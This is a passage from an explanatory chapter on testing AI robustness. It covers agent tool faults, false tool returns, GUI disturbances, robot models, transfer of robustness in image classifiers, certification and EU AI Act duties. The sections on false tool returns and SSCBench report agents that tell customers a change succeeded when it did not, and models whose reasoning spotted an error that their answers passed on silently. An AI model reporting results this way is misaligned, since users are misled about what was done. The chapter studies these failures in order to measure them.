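The tests described so far score a single response to a single input, but an agent acts over many steps, and what a tool returns at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose the clinic adds an agent that moves appointments, and a patient asks to move Thursday's blood test to Monday. The agent looks up the appointment, finds a free slot, changes the booking, confirms the new time to the patient and cancels Thursday's hospital transport. If the calendar returns the wrong date at the first step, the agent may cancel the wrong transport at the last. Tests that add typos or stray sentences to the patient's message would not expose this problem, because the error comes from the calendar.

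Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a similar chain of events in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. Agents can also manage the steps badly, for example by retrying without limit or asking for help too late. Small risks add up over a long task. If 1% of an agent's tool calls cause an error that it never recovers from, and the errors are independent, a task with 20 calls will fail about 18% of the time.

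The right response to an unexpected tool return depends on what has changed and whether the agent can detect it:

| Kind of change | Example for the appointments agent | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | The calendar times out, or returns an error code or unreadable text | Retry a few times, find another route, or report that the booking failed |
| Silent fault | The calendar returns a plausible but wrong date, or confirms a change that it did not save | Check important facts before acting on them |
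| Harmless change | The calendar lists its fields in a new order, renames "date" to "apptDate", or moves a button | Finish the task as before |

Even visible faults can be hard to handle. If the calendar times out while the agent is changing a booking, the change may already have gone through, so an agent that retries without checking could book two appointments.

### Visible faults and harmless changes

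Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into two benchmarks. One, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks. The other, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. Rabanser and colleagues also renamed and reformatted the data that tools returned, and separately reworded the instructions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live version of the study, gives the share of clean performance that each of 15 agents retained:

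| Change | Median agent | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Renamed and reformatted data | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but stumble over wording. However, the fault test seems to have been much milder than its settings suggest. The software was set to trigger a fault on 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An agent would therefore receive a fault on only

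$0.2 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3) = 2.1\%$

of its calls. In a task with ten calls, there is about a 19% chance that the agent meets any fault at all. Without the automatic retries, it would be 89%. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents themselves recover.

The faults were also fairly easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections made up 90% of them, and most of the rest were malformed or empty replies. In the pseudocode, a failed call never reaches the tool, so the test omits the awkward case where the tool makes a change and the call then times out.

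The harmless changes were also mild. For example, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. The agents received tool descriptions with the new names, and the software translated their calls back into the old ones. This tests whether an agent can use an unfamiliar interface, but not whether it copes when a supplier changes the interface without updating the documentation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

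Rewording hurt performance more on open-ended tasks. The lowest score under rewording was 0.60 in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, compared with 0.74 in its *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, a similar misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error grows with each step.

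As of late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it had no results for models released after May. According to the tracker, agents using an earlier version of the software could find GAIA's answers in a file in the same folder or on websites that hosted copies. Anyone testing agents should look for such leaks, because an agent that looks up the answer may do well even when its other tools fail, which can inflate its robustness score. The Princeton team closed the leaks it found before producing the final results.

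### False returns that look correct

Agents do much worse when nothing in the reply shows that it is wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false returns from three tools:

- A web search, for factual questions. In one case, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
- A sub-agent, meaning a second language model that summarised documents. One of its summaries stated that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention.
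- A code executor, for arithmetic. Its results were too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and half of them also had the wrong sign.

The adoption rate is how often a model repeated the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same figure for only those questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. These are averages over the 14 models:

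| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the more informative figure, because a model that doesn't know an answer has little choice but to rely on its tool. With web search, a sensible agent might also trust fresh results over its own memory when a fact could have changed, but the override rate was above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, after reading the false results.

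With the code executor, the override rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano. Most of the 14 models are small or mid-sized, but larger models also had override rates of 33% to 40% on a subset of the search questions (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6).

In the arithmetic tests, six of the models adopted a wrong result 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same result in the prompt. The two set-ups differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It still suggests that developers can't rely on tests with false statements in prompts to show whether a model will reject false results from tools.

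Some models apparently detected the error but still passed it on. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. Doubts about unanswerable questions similarly appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

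False returns do even more harm when a task combines tools. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required retrieving a fact and then calculating with it. Accuracy was above 98% with correct returns but fell to between 20% and 26% when both returns were corrupted.

Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. One likely reason is that the false answer was fixed for each question, so a model that searched again would probably find the same error and have only its own knowledge to contradict it.

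### Whether the agent had the evidence in time

An agent can rely on a false tool result because it never checked it, or because it checked and disregarded what it found. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures in 1,191 runs of five models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, all with injected faults.

In their main example, a customer asks an agent to change a flight. The test software blocks the change, but the booking tool still returns "status: success". The reservation therefore still contains the old flight, and the agent can see this if it opens the reservation again. Two runs might go like this:

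- Run A: The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. Only then does it open the reservation and find the old flight.
- Run B: The agent opens the reservation first and finds the old flight, but still tells the customer that the flight has changed.

Both customers receive the same false information, so a score that counts only false claims would be the same for both runs. But requiring the agent to re-read every reservation before confirming a change would probably fix Run A and not help Run B.

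To tell such runs apart, He and colleagues record $T_E$, the step at which the agent has enough evidence to contradict the false return, and $T_S$, the step at which it first uses the affected fact. The evidence is in time only if $T_E < T_S$. They included a case only if an agent could have obtained the evidence in time through its ordinary tools, and they tested a model on that case only if the model could do the task without the fault.

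Their published figures for the blocked change, counting one run per case and model, give this breakdown:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the result | 57 | 17 |
| After first using the result | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

The agent failed in 101 of 141 runs, a simple failure rate of 72%. It eventually saw the contrary evidence in 44 of the failed runs, but saw it in time in only 17. In the other 84 failed runs, it relied on the message before checking it or without checking it at all. Agents that checked first avoided the error 70% of the time.

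It is debatable whether failing to check should count as a mistake. According to the tool's documentation, "success" meant the change had been saved, and many human clerks would not have checked further. A developer has to decide how much checking to expect, because every extra check takes time. The clinic should probably require its agent to re-read the calendar before cancelling a patient's transport, but not before sending a leaflet.

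GPT-5.6 Luna re-read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never re-read it in 30 runs and relied on the message every time, so we can't tell from its 100% failure rate how it would respond to contrary evidence. The published rates imply that DeepSeek Flash alone accounted for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent had the evidence in time and still got it wrong, so that failure may be less typical than the total suggests.

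These habits also depended on small details of the interface. In 115 matched pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed from one run in each pair a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again. Without the cue, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115. This is better evidence that checking matters than the table above, which compares runs that also differ in other ways.

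Agents can overlook evidence even when it is in view. Another fault moved a customer's return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, yet the agents relied on the false one in all 149 runs.

In 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence arrived too late, the agent no longer stood by its false claim at the end. But the flight was still unchanged, and the customer might already have booked a hotel. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately whether an agent prevented an error and whether it later changed its position. To show that an agent repaired the damage, a tester would also have to check the reservation.

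Scoring these runs automatically is difficult. The best automated method in the study found the exact step where the agent first relied on the false value in only 51% of the runs where this happened. It also wrongly flagged 16 of the 30 runs where the agent had not relied on the false value. Until such tools improve, people need to read at least a sample of the runs.

The clinic could try the same test on its appointments agent, using a copy of the calendar that returns "saved" without saving anything. It should log every calendar read and every message in order, because the final outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent checked the calendar before messaging the patient.

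### Pop-ups and other interruptions

Some agents operate a screen as a person would, by looking at it, clicking and typing. A cookie notice or an incoming call can derail their task.

Early tests used recorded screens. *GUI-Robust* (2025) covers seven kinds of anomaly and compares each agent's actions with a single recorded solution. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out live interaction, and an agent that closes a pop-up in a valid way that differs from the recording may lose marks. *D-GARA* (2025) instead injects pop-ups, system alerts and app crashes while an agent is using an Android device, so testers can see whether the agent returns to its task.

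In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much broader live test, with 207 web and phone tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances change what the agent sees, such as a larger font or an overlay. Others delay the page, change how a control responds, or add confusing labels. The team tested seven agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to the screen. Six used GPT-5.5, and the seventh used Claude Opus 4.8.

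The disturbances reduced each framework's task success by 13.8% to 78.6% relative to its clean score, and lowered the overall safety score. Six of the frameworks used the same model, so the wide range suggests that the surrounding software matters a great deal, although the phone and web frameworks did different tasks.

For these figures, Wu and colleagues counted a task as successful if at least one of three attempts worked (pass@3). They limited each attempt to ten steps, and closing a pop-up takes a step or two, so some agents may have run out of steps on tasks they could otherwise have finished.

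Even when an agent succeeded both with and without disturbances, it took quite different actions. On average, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other was 81% of the sequence's length. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents vary the order of their actions even when nothing has changed.

### Robots

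Robots also have to handle physical changes, such as a bumped camera or a moved cup. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The best of these models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned LIBERO into 10,030 altered tasks by varying seven things: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the wording of the instruction. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models they tested, with two newer systems: ABot-M0, evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026), and the model introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026).

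| System | Original tasks | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 86.8% |

All three systems score about the same on the original tasks, but progress on the altered ones has been uneven. ΔWAM has almost solved the problem of unfamiliar starting poses but does worse than the 2025 model when objects move.

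Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some seem large. In the most extreme cases, they doubled the camera's distance from the scene or swung it far to one side. A factory robot with a fixed camera may never face such a change. The table's columns also aren't matched for difficulty, so the table doesn't prove that camera changes are inherently harder than lighting changes.

The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of 14 overall on LIBERO-Plus, but its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

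Adding a wrist camera to the one watching the scene helped OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded on 56.4% of tasks with a changed viewpoint, compared with 10.4% for a version without the wrist camera. Changing how a model represents movement may help too. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the robot's current view instead of in fixed room coordinates, and reports success rates of 69.7% on camera changes and 66.0% on changes in starting pose.

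Training on varied scenes helped most when the camera changed. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, and its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With changed starting poses, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training scenes contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the camera result may be weak evidence of how the model would handle other kinds.

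OpenVLA-OFT coped with reworded instructions largely by ignoring them, so the small drop in its success, only 16 points, was a misleading sign of robustness. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions altogether, the model did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success on tasks changed in this way fell almost to zero, because the robot usually carried on with the original task.

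## Whether results carry over to inputs outside the suite

The clinic's suite covers typos, dictation errors, pasted signatures and a few other changes, but patients will eventually send messages with problems the suite doesn't include. A good score is evidence of how the system will handle those messages only if robustness to some changes tends to bring robustness to others. A single test can't show whether it does. Three thousand typo cases without a failure limit the plausible failure rate on similar typos, but not on messages that break off halfway.

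The evidence has to come from experiments that test a system on changes that are new to it. Many of the clearest used image classifiers between 2018 and 2021, when researchers usually knew which pictures a network had trained on. Those networks are now obsolete, but the experiments still show what can go wrong.

### Training on one change and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Networks trained on pictures with one kind of distortion were much more accurate than people on new pictures with the same distortion.

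Two of the distortions look very similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. But a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not make networks reliable on unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two types of noise each time. Both networks did well on all eight but got 11% to 14% right on the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. A developer who tested each network only on its eight training distortions would have passed both.

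*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) investigates how similar two changes to a picture must be for robustness to one to carry over to the other. Developers often alter training pictures at random to make a network more robust, a technique called data augmentation. To keep the test fair, they leave out of training the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the standard set of blurred, noisy and foggy photographs. Mintun and colleagues suspected that some augmentations were nearly the same as those corruptions. For example, a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks a lot like one with motion blur. Training on such overlays improved a network's accuracy on motion blur, while training on colour changes did not.

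They measured the similarity with a network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If $f(t)$ is the average change in those features when someone applies the alteration $t$, the distance from a training method to a corruption is

$d = \min_{a} \left\| f(a) - E_c[f(c)] \right\|$

Here $a$ runs over sampled training alterations and $c$ over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the minimum because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. In one experiment, error on a type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise. Across 512 training methods, those with a smaller distance tended to have lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

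Mintun and colleagues then made ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows how many percentage points each training method took off the ordinary network's error rate:

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (adds noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
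| AugMix (layers of simple edits) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C, but on corruptions outside that benchmark AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Broader augmentation methods generally kept more, probably because they are more likely to include something that resembles a new corruption. Some of the gains therefore transferred, but ImageNet-C scores alone were not enough to tell how much.

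### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Artificial fog and noise are at least related to each other, but it is less obvious that robustness to them helps with ordinary photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared both kinds of robustness across 204 ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

More accurate classifiers tend to do better on any photographs, so Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve to 78 ordinary models, which gives the accuracy $\beta(x)$ that a model typically reaches on the shifted photographs if it scores $x$ on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

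$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{standard}}(f)\right)$

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on standard photographs typically score 70% on new ones, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. Model A falls from 80% to 75%, so its effective robustness is 5 points. Model B falls from 90% to 76%, so its effective robustness is −4 points. B is less robust than its accuracy on standard photographs would suggest, but it still gets more of the new ones right, so it is the better choice for a user choosing between the two.

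Effective robustness can improve even as a model becomes less accurate. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on slightly different frames from the same video. But among ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered average accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

Robustness to synthetic corruptions poorly predicted robustness to natural shift when Taori and colleagues compared the two using ImageNetV2, a set of photographs gathered later by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. The correlation between accuracy on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so corruption scores accounted for about 6% of the variation. The correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

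This result supports only a limited conclusion, because the largest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 among the more accurate models was about 2 points, which left little variation for any other score to predict. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so it can't show whether a fog test predicts performance in real fog. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Mintun and colleagues suggest that synthetic tests predict performance on real images when the synthetic and real images look alike, which would explain why studies had disagreed.

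Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 times as many images as usual had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

The curve that Taori and colleagues used fitted ordinary models very closely, which is itself a kind of transfer. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how common such trends are, using more than 3,000 trained models of many designs. They plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data, with both axes stretched near 0% and 100%. The $R^2$ value is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains:

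| Task | Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | A new collection of similar pictures | 0.997 |
| The same | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures (pretrained models) | New locations | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | No clear trend |

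A close fit does not mean a small drop. Miller and colleagues proved that a trend of this kind appears in a simple mathematical model of two bell-shaped classes. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the relationship is approximately

$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) = s \cdot \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{standard}})$

The slope $s$ depends on how the shift changes the distance between the classes and the spread within them. If $s$ is 0.7, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and 95% falls to about 88%. The more accurate model is still more accurate after the shift, but finding the slope requires testing several models on shifted data.

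The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models and that the data keep the same pattern of variation, though the amount can change. Gaussian noise breaks the second assumption because it changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually vary together. When Miller and colleagues generated noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence for their explanation, but a developer can't use it to predict how a new scanner or a new group of patients will differ.

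The tissue slides are the most worrying case. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that when data is noisy and includes irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on ordinary data can even do worse on shifted data.

Models with almost equal accuracy on standard images can differ widely on corrupted ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed. All scored about 75.9% on standard images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst copies probably differed by around ten points. The copies that did well on one corruption were not reliably better on another. Copies of a much larger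 network, pretrained on 300 million images, also varied far more on low-contrast images than on standard ones.

Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed more from one another on pictures from a type of camera they had not trained on. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the real frequency of disease about equally well on four familiar cameras, but they behaved quite differently on the fifth.

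These findings are compatible with the close trends, because Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy. A classifier that scores 90% on clean data will probably also do better on most shifted data than one that scores 70%, but clean scores are little help in predicting which of two classifiers that both score 90% will do better.

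### Models trained on web-scale data

All of these experiments depend on the tester knowing which changes are new to the model, which is much harder to know when the model has trained on a large part of the public web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for pictures like those in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed ones. If a model trained on such a collection does well on ImageNet-C, testers can't tell from its score whether it has learned to handle unexpected damage or has seen this damage before.

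Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches of unrelated images. They tested 58 vision models on 16 categories of object. They also fine-tuned one large model on the exact distortions, to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the object:

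| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

On average, the model got 57% of the distorted pictures right before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Even on stickers, its worst distortion, its accuracy before fine-tuning was well above the 6% expected from guessing. The 57% average is much better than the 11% to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues' networks scored on unfamiliar noise, though the distortions are too different for a strict comparison. The gain of about 30 points from fine-tuning shows that familiarity with the exact distortion still mattered a great deal.

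Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and easily beat them on the other three. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected inputs in general.

This is probably right, but the evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar is weaker than it looks. Some of that evidence is that they are harder for models than ImageNet-C, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Better evidence comes from a standard measure of the distance between image collections, which put the new pictures at about 70 from a sample of the web images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. But collages and glitch art exist online, so the models may have been trained on similar images. The comparison with people uses the best of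 58 models and the best of 19 people in each condition, so it doesn't show that any one model beats people in every condition.

The models and the people often failed on different pictures, even when their accuracy was similar. A tester who picks the distorted images that seem difficult may therefore miss many that the model gets wrong.

### Kinds of change in language models

Researchers have less evidence on whether robustness in language models carries over from one kind of change to another. The October 2026 results from Romanou and colleagues allow a rough check. If robustness were a general trait, the models that lost least from typos and other word-level edits should also have lost least from padding and paraphrases. Across their eight models, the rank correlation between losses from word-level edits and losses from padding is about 0.3. The correlation between losses from padding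 and losses from paraphrases is about −0.5, mainly because GPT-5 was almost unaffected by padding but lost the most from paraphrases. With only eight models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Still, a buyer could not have used a model's padding score to predict its paraphrase score.

Romanou and colleagues also question the common assumption that larger and better-trained models outgrow this sensitivity, since the two commercial models they tested were sensitive too. Their doubt is fair for word-level edits, but both commercial models lost less performance from padding than any of the six open-weight models.

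Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how six changes to the input, including typos and shuffled words, affected the internal workings and answers of four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. Each change produced a recognisable pattern of effects, but the patterns were only partly consistent across models. If this also holds for current models, which are far larger, a developer who replaces a model should rerun the whole suite and not just a sample of it.

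A more direct test would be to train a language model on one kind of perturbation and evaluate it on another, as Geirhos and colleagues did with images. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) comes fairly close, as it fine-tunes programming models on single kinds of perturbation and on mixtures. But it tests the mixture-trained models only on clean inputs and other mixtures, so it can't show how well they handle each kind alone.

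Evidence of transfer is better within one kind of change. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that harmless edits to a prompt can shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction. They estimated this shift from one set of prompt layouts, subtracted it, and tested the result on a different set. The correction recovered an average of 93% of the lost accuracy for Qwen3 8B, 68% for Olmo 3 7B and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, though the results for Llama varied enormously between tasks. It also lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 3% to 5%. New layouts differ only modestly from old ones, so success on them is weak evidence that the correction would work for typos or missing words.

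### What guarantees add

Every result so far comes from samples of inputs, whereas a guarantee covers all the inputs in a defined set or bounds the failure rate under random changes drawn from a defined source.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has some property for every input in a set. Suppose a tiny classifier computes the score $2a - b$ from two measurements and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The clean input is $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and each measurement may be off by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score is

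$2(0.9) - 0.6 = 1.2$

so the answer is "yes" for every one of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If each measurement may be off by 0.6, the lowest score is $2(0.4) - 1.1 = -0.3$, and the guarantee fails.

As such ranges pass through the many layers of a large network, the calculated range usually becomes wider than the true one, so the method may fail to prove something that is true. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on assessing neural networks, notes that these methods usually need approximations because networks have so many inputs and parameters.

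For text, the possible changes are sometimes few enough to test them all. A message of 60 letters has 59 places where a patient could swap two neighbouring letters, so the clinic can run all 59 versions. If every version gets the original label, and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, then no single swap in that message changes the label. Testing five swaps at a time would require about 5 million versions and would still not cover a missing word.

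The proof also covers only the stated property, usually that the answer stays the same, so a consistently wrong classifier could pass, just as it could pass a metamorphic test. ISO/IEC similarly distinguishes stability from robustness, because a system can have either without the other. When conditions change, the assessor has to check whether they still fall within the set the proof covers. A proof about small changes to each pixel does not extend to fog, which changes many pixels a lot.

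#### Statistical certification

Statistical certification gives up certainty for every input and instead bounds how often a system fails under a defined random perturbation. The method that Zhou and colleagues use starts from the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong one. The answer is right as long as the margin is above zero. Suppose random typos give a message a margin with mean $\mu$, which is positive, and standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard result, Chebyshev's inequality, then gives

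$P(\text{wrong answer}) \leq \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$

If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, at most 6.25% of the garbled versions get a wrong answer. If the standard deviation is 2, the bound is 25%. In that second case, the true rate would be only about 2% if the margins followed a bell curve, but the bound is higher because it has to hold for any distribution.

Zhou and colleagues certified an example if the bound on its failure rate was 10% or lower. The table shows the average share of examples that they could certify with Chebyshev's inequality, before and after their correction. The text edits included keyboard typos, look-alike characters and stray markup:

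| Model | Layout changes: before | After | Text edits: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 56% | 32% | 64% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 9% | 36% | 9% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 21% | 30% |

The models answered certified examples correctly almost every time, so the bounds were cautious. But most examples had no certificate at first, even though Zhou and colleagues had chosen classification tasks that the models did fairly well on with clean prompts.

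Such a certificate would help the clinic, but its 10% limit, like the zero-failure bound, would hold only if the generated typos resembled the patients' own. The limit is also an average over the random typos, so the classifier could fail on every typo that turns "no" into "now" and still be certified if such typos made up less than 10% of the total.

### General or specific robustness

One reading of this evidence is that robustness comes mostly from broad capability, so a better model will also cope better with changes that nobody tested. The close trends that Miller and colleagues found support this, as do the results on artificial distortions, where the best vision models now match or beat people. More accurate speech recognisers also tended to be more robust. On this reading, a developer with limited time might do better to switch to a stronger model than to add one more kind of typo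 to the suite.

The other reading is that a system becomes robust to particular changes and others that closely resemble them. The clearest support comes from the two types of noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, but Patch Gaussian's vanishing gain and the tissue slides from a new hospital also support it. This reading can also explain much of the progress since. If a few similar examples in training are enough, a model trained on billions of web images may be robust to thousands of specific changes. This would look like general robustness until the model was given something not found on the web.

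The first reading seems more useful for choosing between models of clearly different ability, but the second is the safer assumption when deciding whether a particular system meets a safety limit on an untested kind of input. Even if the underlying model is very capable, the clinic can't conclude from good results on typos that its classifier will catch 95% of urgent messages that break off halfway.

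Developers can partly measure transfer themselves. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the kinds of change, as well as the data, into one group for development and a dissimilar group for the final test. The clinic could build its classifier using typos and signatures, while a nurse outside the team writes cut-off messages and messages in two languages and withholds them until the final test. If accuracy drops by 4 points on the first group and 15 on the second, the clinic's suite makes the classifier look more robust than it is. This test still covers only two new kinds of change, however many messages the nurse writes. Once the clinic has used the results to improve the classifier, the nurse has to think of new kinds for the next test.

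## What developers are asked to record

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to document robustness tests like these. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

### What the law requires

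*Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains the Act's aims for robustness, though recitals create no duties of their own. It lists "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations" as things a system should withstand, and suggests that systems could safely interrupt their own operation when they meet an anomaly or leave preset boundaries. The clinic's classifier would do this by passing a message to reception.

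The binding rule is Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. It says high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise in the system or its surroundings, particularly through contact with people or other systems. This wording seems broad enough to cover both a patient's typos and a calendar that returns the wrong date. Article 15(5) separately covers attacks, including adversarial examples.

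Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness that the provider tested for and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Some papers number the paragraphs of Article 15 differently. For example, Tamponi and colleagues cite 15.3 for the duty in Article 15(4).

The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" sets no pass mark. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness.

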